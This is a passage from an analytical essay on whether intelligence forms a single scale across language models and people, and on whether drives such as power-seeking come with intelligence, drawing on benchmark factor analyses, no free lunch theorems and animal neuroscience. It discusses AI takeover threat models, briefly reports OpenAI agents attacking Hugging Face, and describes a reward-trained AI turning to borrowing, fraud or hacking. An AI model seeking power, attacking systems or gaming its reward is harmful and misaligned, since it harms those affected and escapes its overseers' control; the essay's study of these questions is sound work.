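The tests by Haznitrama and colleagues, which used older models, show that models also fail at different things than people do. In the search for hidden tokens, people struggled to remember which boxes they had already opened, and they scored almost perfectly once they could see a record. The models had that record from the start, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when text was added, although the text contained no new information.

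A strong general factor is compatible with all of this. Like g, it reflects only differences between test-takers, so an ability that every model has, or none has, can't show up in it. The ADeLe Team, researchers who propose a different way to evaluate AI, make this point and conclude that factor analysis is a poor guide to models that change so quickly. They also find it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities while calling their abilities "jagged," meaning that models do well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. But both descriptions can be true, because the factor is based on comparing models with one another, while jaggedness is based on comparing them with people.

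### Several scales in place of one

The ADeLe Team start from a list of abilities instead of trying to discover them in the scores. Their 18 scales, published in *Nature* in 2026, include reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. For each scale, experts helped write a guide for rating how much of that ability a question requires. The team rate a large set of questions, measure how often a model succeeds at each level, and use the resulting profile to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly.

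The researchers tested these predictions on 15 models, including GPT-4o and others that are now old. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first in 73 to 85% of cases, depending on the model, even for kinds of task the method had not seen. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The result shows that a profile carries useful information, but not that models have eighteen abilities, because the researchers chose that number.

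Epoch AI now calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and computer security. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with 160 overall. The method scales every score to the general index, so it can't show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

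A four-axis version of the Epoch index, from August 2026, also scores people, from average adults to committees of experts. One axis can't describe both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and below human experts on abstract puzzles. These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores. The calculation did not produce a single set of axes until the researchers added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill.

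### What survives of the critics' claim

Pinker's claim that the parts of intelligence don't add up to one quantity is wrong for comparisons among present language models. Their scores can be combined into one quantity at least as well as human scores can, so Alexander's statement that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 has a clear meaning. The claim is much stronger for comparisons between models and people, because a single scale would have to rank a machine both above and below an expert. The question of when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence" therefore has different answers for different abilities.

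LeCun makes a stronger claim, that general intelligence does not exist at all. Mistakes on easy questions are weak support for this claim. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a group of academics' reply that no individual can do every cognitive task and that general intelligence has never required this. But the size of the general factor does not refute LeCun, because many separate abilities that improve together would produce the same factor.

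The contingent explanation is close to Tooby's view of a capable mind as a collection of specialized abilities, except that evolution produced these abilities in animals and developers pay to produce them in AI. If it is right, Burnham expects models to keep improving at almost everything, but only as long as developers can pay for each improvement separately. That would count against a sudden, self-sustaining leap in every ability at once, but it would not stop a well-funded developer from building a machine that outperforms people at most of them.

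## Does the risk argument need intelligence to be a single scale?

Even if a well-funded developer could improve one ability after another, a critic can still object that no system can become good at everything. In the Popular Science extract, Pinker compares the intelligence that alarmists imagine to "a miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being, knows the position and motion of every particle and can calculate the future from them. Pinker argues that real thinkers lack this overview and must gather knowledge one domain at a time.

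Tooby suggests that the domains stay separate because a brain can hold only compressed shortcuts for dealing with a world far larger than any brain or computer. Effective compression discards nearly everything, so a shortcut that suits one kind of problem has probably lost what another kind needs. He rejects the intuition, which a parent and child seem to illustrate, that a more intelligent being knows everything a less intelligent one knows and more. He writes that combining specialists narrows the range of problems on which a mind is an idiot but never eliminates it.

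LeCun extends the point to people in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Manyika, a senior Google executive. LeCun, who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, says human intelligence is very specialised because evolution kept what helped our species to survive. If it were general, he argues, a $30 gadget could not beat its owner at chess. If all three are right, a machine will have its own strengths and blind spots, and will never become more intelligent than people in every way.

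### What the no free lunch theorems prove

LeCun supports his view with a family of mathematical results, the *no free lunch theorems*. Suppose a learner has to say which of four mushrooms are poisonous and already knows the answer for three. The fourth could be poisonous or safe, and any guess will be right in one case and wrong in the other. If both cases count equally, no method of guessing does better than a coin toss. David Wolpert and others proved general versions of this in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems.

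Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a more surprising example. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers for 0 belongs to an equal share of them. For example, the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, turns 0 into 9. Most people would still guess that the hidden rule turns 0 into 0, because they have an *inductive bias*, a prior preference for some patterns over others.

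Experience alone can't create a preference for some rules over others. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule and die if they answer the day's question wrongly. Those that survive three days have answered three questions correctly, but they do no better than chance on the fourth day unless some rules were more common than others in the first generation.

The theorems therefore rule out a learner that is best whatever the world is like, so LeCun is right that a completely general intelligence in this sense can't exist. But the theorems apply to people as much as to machines. A mushroom expert does no better than a coin toss at spotting the poisonous ones when performance is averaged over every possible list of answers. Real experts do much better than a coin toss, so the real world must be unlike most possible worlds. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of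 Universal Induction* (2011), it is absurd to assume that random data is as likely as structured data in any real situation.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real-world domains share enough structure for one learner to handle many of them. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, arranged the numbers as images, and trained networks designed for vision on them. The networks generalised well, although the tables had none of the spatial patterns of a photograph. The researchers also found that language models favour simple sequences even before training. They conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many domains.

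Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal learner of this kind. It predicts with every possible computer program at once, gives more weight to shorter programs, and can consult all the information already available to it. They prove that a rival can predict much better than this learner only if the rival's own code contains further information about the data. Specialists can therefore do better because they start with relevant knowledge, and generality is not a handicap in itself. But the ideal learner needs unlimited computing power, which no real machine has. Limited resources are the better argument for specialisation, and the theorems don't show how capable a machine with large but limited resources can be.

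For the same reason, Tooby's law is too strong. If problems in the real world share structure, a program that helps with one can help with others, and language models that lead on one benchmark tend to lead on the rest. The law is more plausible as a claim about trade-offs within a system of fixed size.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 LeCun told a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" and that human generality was an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given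 enough time, memory and data, and he counted brains and large AI models as approximate examples. LeCun had said that people are bad at chess because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that even if the brain could learn anything in principle, finite memory, time and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources and the paper is about what it learns with the resources it has. The risk argument depends instead on how well machines will do with their resources compared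 with people with theirs. LeCun agrees with Hassabis on that. He told Manyika that machines will some day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains." His reassurance on the podcast was that an intelligent system need not want to dominate, which is the objection about drives.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal and aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, but leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. They argue that a specialist will beat a generalist given equal resources. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, and they think people should not rely on the same AI to do that and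 fold laundry.

That may be good engineering advice, but it offers little reassurance about control. A generalist could outdo people without beating the best specialised program, and it could run that program itself. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a generalist could match specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. An AI that could quickly learn to beat humans at any human task would soon fit Soares's description of superintelligence, which he also framed task by task. LeCun's substitute for AGI therefore includes the ability that the takeover argument starts from.

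### Definitions with and without a scale

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to shape the risk argument, defines intelligence modestly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), as roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." He pictures intelligence as one axis of a graph, with final goals on the other, but his argument would not change if he replaced that axis with a list of separate skills. He also says that an agent could be superintelligent without reasoning perfectly about means and ends in every domain.

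Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do put intelligence on a single scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they compare many definitions and distil them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
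- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit.

Suppose there are only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects rewards of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and scores about 0.106. Agent B expects 0.4 and 1.0, and scores about 0.081. A is more intelligent by this measure, but B would score higher if the two environments counted equally. The ranking depends on the weights, which in turn depend on the programming language used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference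 for simplicity on which the weights are based. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that a computer can only approach the true value, which makes the formula hard to turn into a test.

Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition infeasible because no finite system can perform strongly in every computable environment. But the formula can still rank agents that fail in most environments, so the objection applies to perfection as a goal, not to comparing agents. The formula also doesn't require intelligence to be one thing inside the agent. Legg and Hutter treat it as the effect of whatever capacities the agent has, so a bundle of Pinker's gadgets could score highly.

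François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed an alternative in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it must generalise. By this definition, a program that masters a card game after ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if they end up playing equally well. Chollet built a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that such a benchmark may measure only skill at one class of puzzle.

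Chollet's measure captures only part of what matters to the risk argument. A program that learned to break into computers through a billion attempts would show little intelligence in his sense, yet it could do as much damage as one that learned in a week. Efficient learning would matter most in situations the machine wasn't trained for, and many of those would probably arise if people tried to stop it.

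### Enough ability in the domains that matter

Defenders of the risk argument can reply that it does not need intelligence to be a single scale. Suppose a third agent, C, joins the example above and expects 0.9 and 1.0 in the two environments. C does at least as well as A and B in both and better than each of them in at least one, so it ranks first whatever the weights. In the same way, a machine that surpassed people at planning, persuasion, programming and science would be better able than people to gain control, even if nobody could say how to weigh programming against persuasion. It could still be worse than people at other tasks, such as folding laundry. The no free lunch theorems do not rule this out, because these four skills cover a small and highly structured part of all possible problems.

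This reply rebuts the claim that the whole risk argument fails if intelligence is not a single scale. But its defenders must now argue for each ability separately. A machine that lacked one important ability, such as keeping power stations running, could remain dependent on people, though it might get around this by paying or deceiving some of them.

Some popular versions of the argument rely on a single scale. The analogy with people's treatment of animals, for example, assumes that whoever is ahead is ahead in everything. A machine might instead be far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others, and the outcome of a conflict would depend on which. Alexander's forecast that the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-6 will pass the human level has a similar weakness, because the trend will pass it at different times for different abilities. People would have more warning if machines became excellent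 at science before deception than if the order were reversed.

The prediction of a sudden runaway also relies on a single scale, though less obviously. The feedback loop needs only one ability, since an AI that is good at designing AI systems could design a better designer. But the predicted result is a machine far better than people at everything, so the gains must spread from AI research to persuasion, strategy and laboratory science. They would spread by themselves in Burnham's "deep" world, but in his "contingent" one the machine would have to improve each ability separately. It might do that much faster than human developers, but any plan that needed all the abilities would have to wait for the one that improved most slowly.

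### Pinker's 2018 picture in late 2026

Some of Pinker's confidence in 2018 came from the AI of the day. He wrote that each system was an "idiot savant," with little ability to handle problems it was not set up to solve. A captioning program had described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program could fail after a slight change in the scoring rules. The general claim no longer holds, since one model now writes software, proves theorems and answers questions about history. Earlier in 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder. He thought they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The second gap has since narrowed, at least in mathematics, with the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

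Pinker's remark that he knew of no projects to build AGI was mistaken even in 2018. Legg was already working at DeepMind in 2011, when he and Veness wrote of "the quest for generally intelligent machines." Pinker also observed that no program had moved towards taking over the lab. That is harder to say since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although they did not try to take over OpenAI. He also thought city streets were not ready for driverless taxis, which now carry passengers in several cities.

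His complaint that the concept of AGI is "barely coherent" has held up better. Eight years later, Goldfeder and colleagues found no agreed definition. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" AGI, while some academics said AGI had already arrived. AI systems are also still brittle, though less so than before, and even the best models make mistakes on easy questions. Physical skill lags too. LeCun said in December 2025 that robots still can't do what any cat can.

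Pinker was also right that the advances of the 2010s came from faster chips and more data, not from a better understanding of intelligence. He took this as a reason to expect narrow programs, but the same approach later produced broad ones. His remark that there were "no signs of foom" now needs qualifying. No machine has suddenly gone from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, but developers have begun using their models to help build the next ones, and a runaway would depend on that kind of feedback.

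Pinker's deeper point was that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, which faster computing doesn't speed up. This argument remains strong for medicine and materials, where somebody has to run the experiment. It is much weaker for programs and mathematical proofs because, as LeCun notes, a computer can run and check them, so a system can test its own attempts. Much of AI research, the field that matters most for runaway self-improvement, consists of writing and testing programs, so Pinker's argument is weak there too, at least until the work requires more chips or experiments outside the computer.

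## Where in the brain do drives come from?

Pinker, Zador and LeCun separate intelligence from motivation mainly on evolutionary grounds. If they are right, an experimenter should be able to switch on a drive without changing what an animal knows, and to take away much of its intelligence without taking away its drives. Neuroscientists have done both, mostly in rats and mice.

### Switching on hunger and attack

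The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains cells called AgRP neurons, which become much more active when an animal goes without food. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) gave these cells in mice a light-sensitive protein, so that flashes of light made the cells fire. Activating only 800 of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain set off voracious eating within minutes. The effect grew with the number of responsive cells and with the rate and length of the flashes. The light made the mice eat but not drink, and they needed no training.

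Mice that have just eaten their fill eat again when researchers activate these neurons, and adult mice that lose them starve to death within days, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*. But destroying the same cells in newborn mice has little effect on feeding, according to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, so a young brain can apparently produce hunger in some other way. The experiments that used light to activate the neurons also don't show that mice are born knowing what food is, because the mice had been eating all their lives and the light only changed how much they wanted food.

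Aggression can be switched on in a similar way. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus of male mice. Males rarely attack females or castrated males, but most did so within four or five seconds when light activated these neurons. Some attacked an inflated glove.

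| Target | Males that attacked under the light |
|---|---|
| Female or castrated male | 11 of 16 |
| Anaesthetised mouse, lying still | 6 of 10 |
| Anaesthetised mouse, moved by the experimenters | 10 of 10 |
| Inflated glove, lying still | 2 of 8 |
| Inflated glove, moved by the experimenters | 6 of 8 |

The light provoked no attacks in five mice that had the protein only in neighbouring regions. The researchers also used a drug to silence the attack neurons in 33 males. The males then took longer to attack and attacked for less time, and a quarter of them never attacked. The drug did not change the males' coordination or mating, and their aggression returned within eight days.

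Unlike a reflex, the switch worked only in some situations. In an empty cage, the light had no obvious effect beyond some extra exploring. Before a male mounted a female, the light made him attack her in more than 80% of trials, but it often failed during mating. Lin and colleagues also found that most of the cells that fired only at the sight or smell of another male fired below their resting rate near a female. One drive can suppress another, and the animal's situation helps determine which prevails.

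Much of this fits Pinker's remark about despots and testosterone-sensitive circuits. The attack region is rich in receptors for sex hormones, and electrically stimulating the same part of the hypothalamus triggers aggression in cats, rats, chickens and monkeys, as *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports. *Aggression Unleashed* (2024) adds that the region also regulates whether mice seek out fights. But attack differs from dominance, because an animal that holds a rank has to remember which animals it has beaten and which have beaten it, and a mouse biting a glove needs no such memory.

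### Animals without a cortex

The cerebral cortex is the outer layer of the brain, and in mammals most of it is neocortex, the part that contributes most to perception, planning and language. Rats can live without a cortex. Merker (2007), reviewing experiments in which it was removed, writes that a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with these rats in an ordinary cage. They groom, play, swim, climb, eat and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate with normal partners, though they leave out some steps and perform others oddly, and females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise their young. *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy* (Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell, 1976) reports similar results in cats. Kittens whose cortex was removed when they were newborn grew up to eat, drink and groom adequately and to show normal maternal behaviour, and two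 of them learned to choose between visual patterns in a maze.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch pairs of rats for half an hour and say which rat in each pair had no cortex. According to *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), twelve chose the wrong one, usually because the rat without a cortex seemed more engaged and curious. This was a classroom exercise, not a careful trial, and the extra activity may have been a symptom of the missing cortex. Cats without a cortex fly into extreme rages at things an intact cat would barely notice, which suggests that the cortex normally restrains some drives.

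Removing a rat's neocortex mostly impairs its judgement and skill. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) notes that rats without a neocortex often feed or fight at the wrong time or place. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that they do badly at complex spatial tasks and easily get trapped on platforms. They can still learn simple things. In an experiment described in *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem*, rats that had lost 98.8% of their neocortex needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the first stage of training for a food reward.

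Damage further down has a very different effect. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren studied ten rats whose brainstems were cut off from the regions above, including the hypothalamus. The rats did nothing spontaneously except groom themselves, but a pinch of the tail or water on the fur could still set off well-coordinated running, jumping and climbing. The brainstem can evidently produce these movements by itself, but an animal also needs the hypothalamus and nearby regions to go looking for food or a mate.

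People depend on the cortex far more than rats do. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* points out that severe damage to the human cortex destroys all signs of awareness and intention. But some children are born with almost no cortex, and Merker reports that they smile and laugh with pleasure and cry or arch their backs at things they dislike. These simple reactions fall short of the range of purposeful behaviour that rats retain, so the rat experiments are a poor guide to what a person could do without a cortex, though a better one to where likes and dislikes begin.

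### Hawkins's argument

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded a company to study the neocortex, used this division of labour to argue against fears of AI. His argument has four steps.

1. The neocortex learns a model of the world, much as a cartographer makes a map.
2. A model has no motives of its own. A map can help a traveller or an invading army, but it does not want to go anywhere.
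3. Hunger, fear, lust and ambition come from older parts of the brain, which engineers do not need to copy in order to build an intelligent machine.
4. A machine that copies only the neocortex will therefore have no wish to survive or dominate, unless somebody adds one.

The terms "old brain" and "new brain," which Hawkins uses, come from a discredited theory. In the 1960s and 1970s, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean divided the human forebrain into a reptilian part, an early mammalian part (the "limbic system") and a recent mammalian part, and compared them to "three interconnected biological computers." Carl Sagan popularized the idea. In the popular version, each new group of animals gained a new layer, so human reason sits on top of mammalian emotion, which sits on top of reptilian instinct.

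Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, write that scientists who study the evolution of nervous systems agree that the brain did not evolve by adding new layers over a reptilian core. All vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, which have changed in size and form in different lineages. Reptiles and mammals are separate branches from a shared ancestor, so mammals did not pass through a reptile stage. Cesario and colleagues also looked at 20 introductory psychology textbooks and found that only two of the 14 that covered brain evolution got it right. The biologist PZ Myers, who quotes the survey in *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?* (2020), studied fish brains as a graduate student and remarks that they have all the pieces too.

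Hawkins's argument can survive this correction because it depends on different parts of the brain doing different jobs, not on the order in which those parts evolved. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) raises a more serious objection, that "cognitive" and "non-cognitive" regions can't be separated at all, because all behaviour depends on several regions and the cortex and the structures beneath it work and evolve together. The rats without a cortex don't answer this objection, because they show that drives can survive without most of the cortex, whereas Hawkins needs to show that the cortex can remain intelligent without the drives.

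Nobody has kept an isolated cortex alive and found it intelligent, but an experiment with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, is suggestive. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice were still able to move and swallow, but within a few weeks of birth they hardly moved, and they stopped eating and drinking. They died unless the researchers gave them a drug that the brain turns into dopamine. A brain without motivation may well be safe, as Hawkins expects, but this experiment suggests it would also do very little.

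### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, keeps the division of labour but drops the evolutionary layers. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), he sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch.

- The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. It starts life producing useless, more or less random outputs and becomes useful through experience, like an artificial neural network.
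- The *steering subsystem* is the remainder, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genes specify its circuits. It produces some behaviour directly and also sends the learning subsystem signals, including reward, that shape what it learns.

The amygdala belongs to the old "limbic system," but Byrnes puts it with the cortex because he thinks both learn from scratch. Rats without a cortex therefore still have a good deal of learning machinery, which may be why they can learn simple tasks.

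A mouse's escape from birds illustrates why a brain needs both parts. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means that a hawk is diving. The visual cortex might eventually learn to recognise such shapes, but genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, and so cannot wire those neurons to the muscles for running. The mouse therefore needs a separate, cruder detector that is present from birth, and it has one in the brainstem. The same reasoning implies that the steering subsystem has no representation of anything abstract, such as debt or popularity, unless some pathway supplies it.

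Byrnes suggests that a human cortex and a squirrel cortex learn different things largely because their steering subsystems reward different things, such as social status in people and burying nuts in squirrels, though he admits this is oversimplified. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes its author's similar 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, each teaching a different part of the cortex what the animal needs to know. The division between a learning cortex and a steering subsystem is a hypothesis, and how far the cortex starts from scratch remains open to dispute. But the hypothesis raises the question, which Hawkins's map does not, of how an animal with a few built-in rewards comes to want so many other things.

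### How rewards create new wants

Psychologists and computer scientists have a simple model of the process. Suppose that a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice, which counts as a reward of 1. The *value* of the light is the reward the monkey expects after seeing it, and it starts at 0. The difference between the reward that arrives and the reward that the monkey expects is the *prediction error*. After each trial,

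new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error.

If the learning rate is 0.5, the first drop of juice produces an error of 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5, so the value rises to 0.75, and on the third it reaches 0.875. The value approaches 1, and learning slows as the juice becomes less surprising.

*Temporal-difference learning*, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, extends this rule to chains of events by treating the value of the next event as if it were a reward:

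prediction error = reward now + value of the next event − value of the present event.

Suppose a tone always comes before the light and both start with a value of 0. On the first trial the light has no value when it appears, so the tone gains nothing. On the second trial the light is worth 0.5, so the tone's value rises to 0.25. The values change as follows.

| After trial | Value of the light | Value of the tone |
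|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Juice never comes directly after the tone. The tone gains value only because it comes before the light, which already has value. Anything that reliably came before the tone would gain value too. In this way, a single innate reward can give value to a long chain of things that the genes never specified.

Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in a pattern that closely resembles the prediction error. Wolfram Schultz recorded from them in monkeys during the 1990s. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. In the model, a light with a value of 0.875 that appears without warning produces an error of +0.875, the juice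 that follows produces only +0.125, and missing juice produces −0.875. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out the match in 1997.

Later experiments suggested that dopamine causes the learning rather than merely accompanying it. A rat that already expects sugar after a sound learns little about a light added to the sound, because the sugar is no surprise. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived, and the rats did learn that the light predicted sugar. Some neuroscientists still dispute that dopamine signals exactly this error in predicting reward. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued that it instead helps animals work out which earlier events led to a reward. On either account, animals come to pursue other things because those things lead to innate rewards.

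Innate drives also affect how rewarding something is. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* links the AgRP neurons to learning from reward. Hunger therefore makes a mouse eat and also strengthens habits and preferences that lead to food, some of which may last after the hunger has gone.

### When means become ends

Money is a learned reward. No innate circuit responds to banknotes, but most people come to want them because they lead to food, comfort and status. Chimpanzees can learn to want tokens in a similar way. In 1936 John Wolfe taught some to exchange poker chips for grapes at a vending machine, and they then worked for chips that they could not spend until later. Like money and poker chips, power and resources are useful because they can lead to many different rewards.

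By the simple rule above, a learned want should fade when the reward stops. If the juice never comes again, the value of the light halves on every trial, from 0.875 to about 0.44 and then 0.22, and after five trials it is below 0.03. Gordon Allport, a psychologist at Harvard, thought that human motives often don't fade this way. In 1937 he proposed the *functional autonomy* of motives, the idea that something a person first pursues as a means can become an end in itself. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a rich banker. A miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps saving after the need has gone, and a craftsman who no longer depends on his reputation still can't bear to do a careless job.

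Critics can explain these cases without functional autonomy, because other rewards could be sustaining the old motive. The sea also offers adventure and company, and the craftsman may enjoy the admiration of others. Laboratory evidence for something like Allport's idea is narrower. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing as before. These rats were pressing out of habit, however, and may not have wanted anything from the lever.

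Olds's stock-market machine seeks power because it reasons that power will make it more money, and it would presumably stop if power no longer helped. A learned drive for power might not stop so readily, and it would require no reasoning, only a history in which gaining control of something regularly came before a reward. Reinforcement learning could in principle give an AI such a history, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it has.

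### Which rewards should a machine have?

Byrnes thinks Hawkins's reassurance fails even if a cortex is harmless on its own, because "a cortex by itself was never the plan." A useful machine has to act, so it needs something that functions as a steering subsystem. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* compares the whole system to a type of reinforcement learning in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow, as the values of the light and the tone do. Byrnes sorts the candidate rewards for such a system into three groups.

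Some drives may be necessary for intelligence. Programs that learned to play Atari games from the score alone made almost no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, until researchers also rewarded them for finding something new. Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like AI to need an equivalent of curiosity, at least early in its training, and perhaps a tendency to attend to people and language. Later it might seek new information simply because it had learned that information is useful.

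Other human drives, such as hunger, fear of spiders, sympathy, guilt and the desire for status, probably aren't necessary for intelligence. Byrnes argues that some sociopaths understand the world perfectly well and can carry out elaborate plans, although they lack most people's social feelings. He also points to people with autism or schizophrenia, and to a well-known patient without an amygdala who has few negative social emotions. All are intelligent, and their social drives vary widely. The comparison is loose, since none of them lacks social drives altogether, but it supports the critics' claim that intelligence does not bring a desire for status. It also implies that intelligence does not bring sympathy, so an AI like Pinker's self-sacrificing shmoo is no more likely to appear by default than a tyrannical one.

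The remaining candidates are rewards that no animal has had. A developer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it when a bank balance rises, and Byrnes expects this to work well until the AI is capable enough to discover borrowing, fraud or hacking. Choosing a better reward is a separate design problem, which *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* treats as unsolved.

Byrnes is writing about machines that learn as he thinks brains do, so his forecast applies only partly to language models, which learn from reward only after pretraining. Neuroscience gives the critics good reason to doubt that hunger, fear or a taste for fighting would appear in either kind of machine just because it was intelligent, since in animals those drives depend on circuits that genes build. But they can't infer from this that a machine trained on rewards would want only what its designers intended,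 because rewards can also create new wants. A monkey, for example, learns to want to hear a particular tone after the tone has been paired with a few dozen drops of juice.

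## Do smarter animals and people seek more power?

Experiments on rats and mice separate intelligence from drives within a single brain, while Zador and LeCun's 2019 Scientific American article compares species with one another and people with one another. They write that female Asian elephants have no clear dominance ranks, that female orangutans do not seek dominance, that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence, and that people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us." Research supports some of these claims better than others.

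### Elephants

The elephant claim holds up well for one population. In *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*, de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016) observed elephants in a Sri Lankan national park for almost six years. They recorded only 75 interactions in which one female gave way to another or asserted herself, for example by laying her trunk over the other's back. Researchers had seen 264 such interactions in a Kenyan population of African savannah elephants, in far fewer hours.

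The researchers then asked whether the results added up to a ranking. If contests were decided by chance, a female who had met two others would beat one and lose to the other about half the time. In a perfect ranking, this would happen only when she ranked between them, about a third of the time. Their counts work out to 47% for the Asian elephants, close to chance, and 37% for the African ones, close to a perfect ranking. Age still mattered a little in Sri Lanka, where the older female won 56% of the contests and the younger one won 19%. The rest were between females of similar age.

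Chelliah, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Mongabay (2016) that elephants might settle their ranks through scent, posture or sounds too low for people to hear. De Silva and colleagues think a strong hidden hierarchy is unlikely, because they counted signs of submission as well as aggression.

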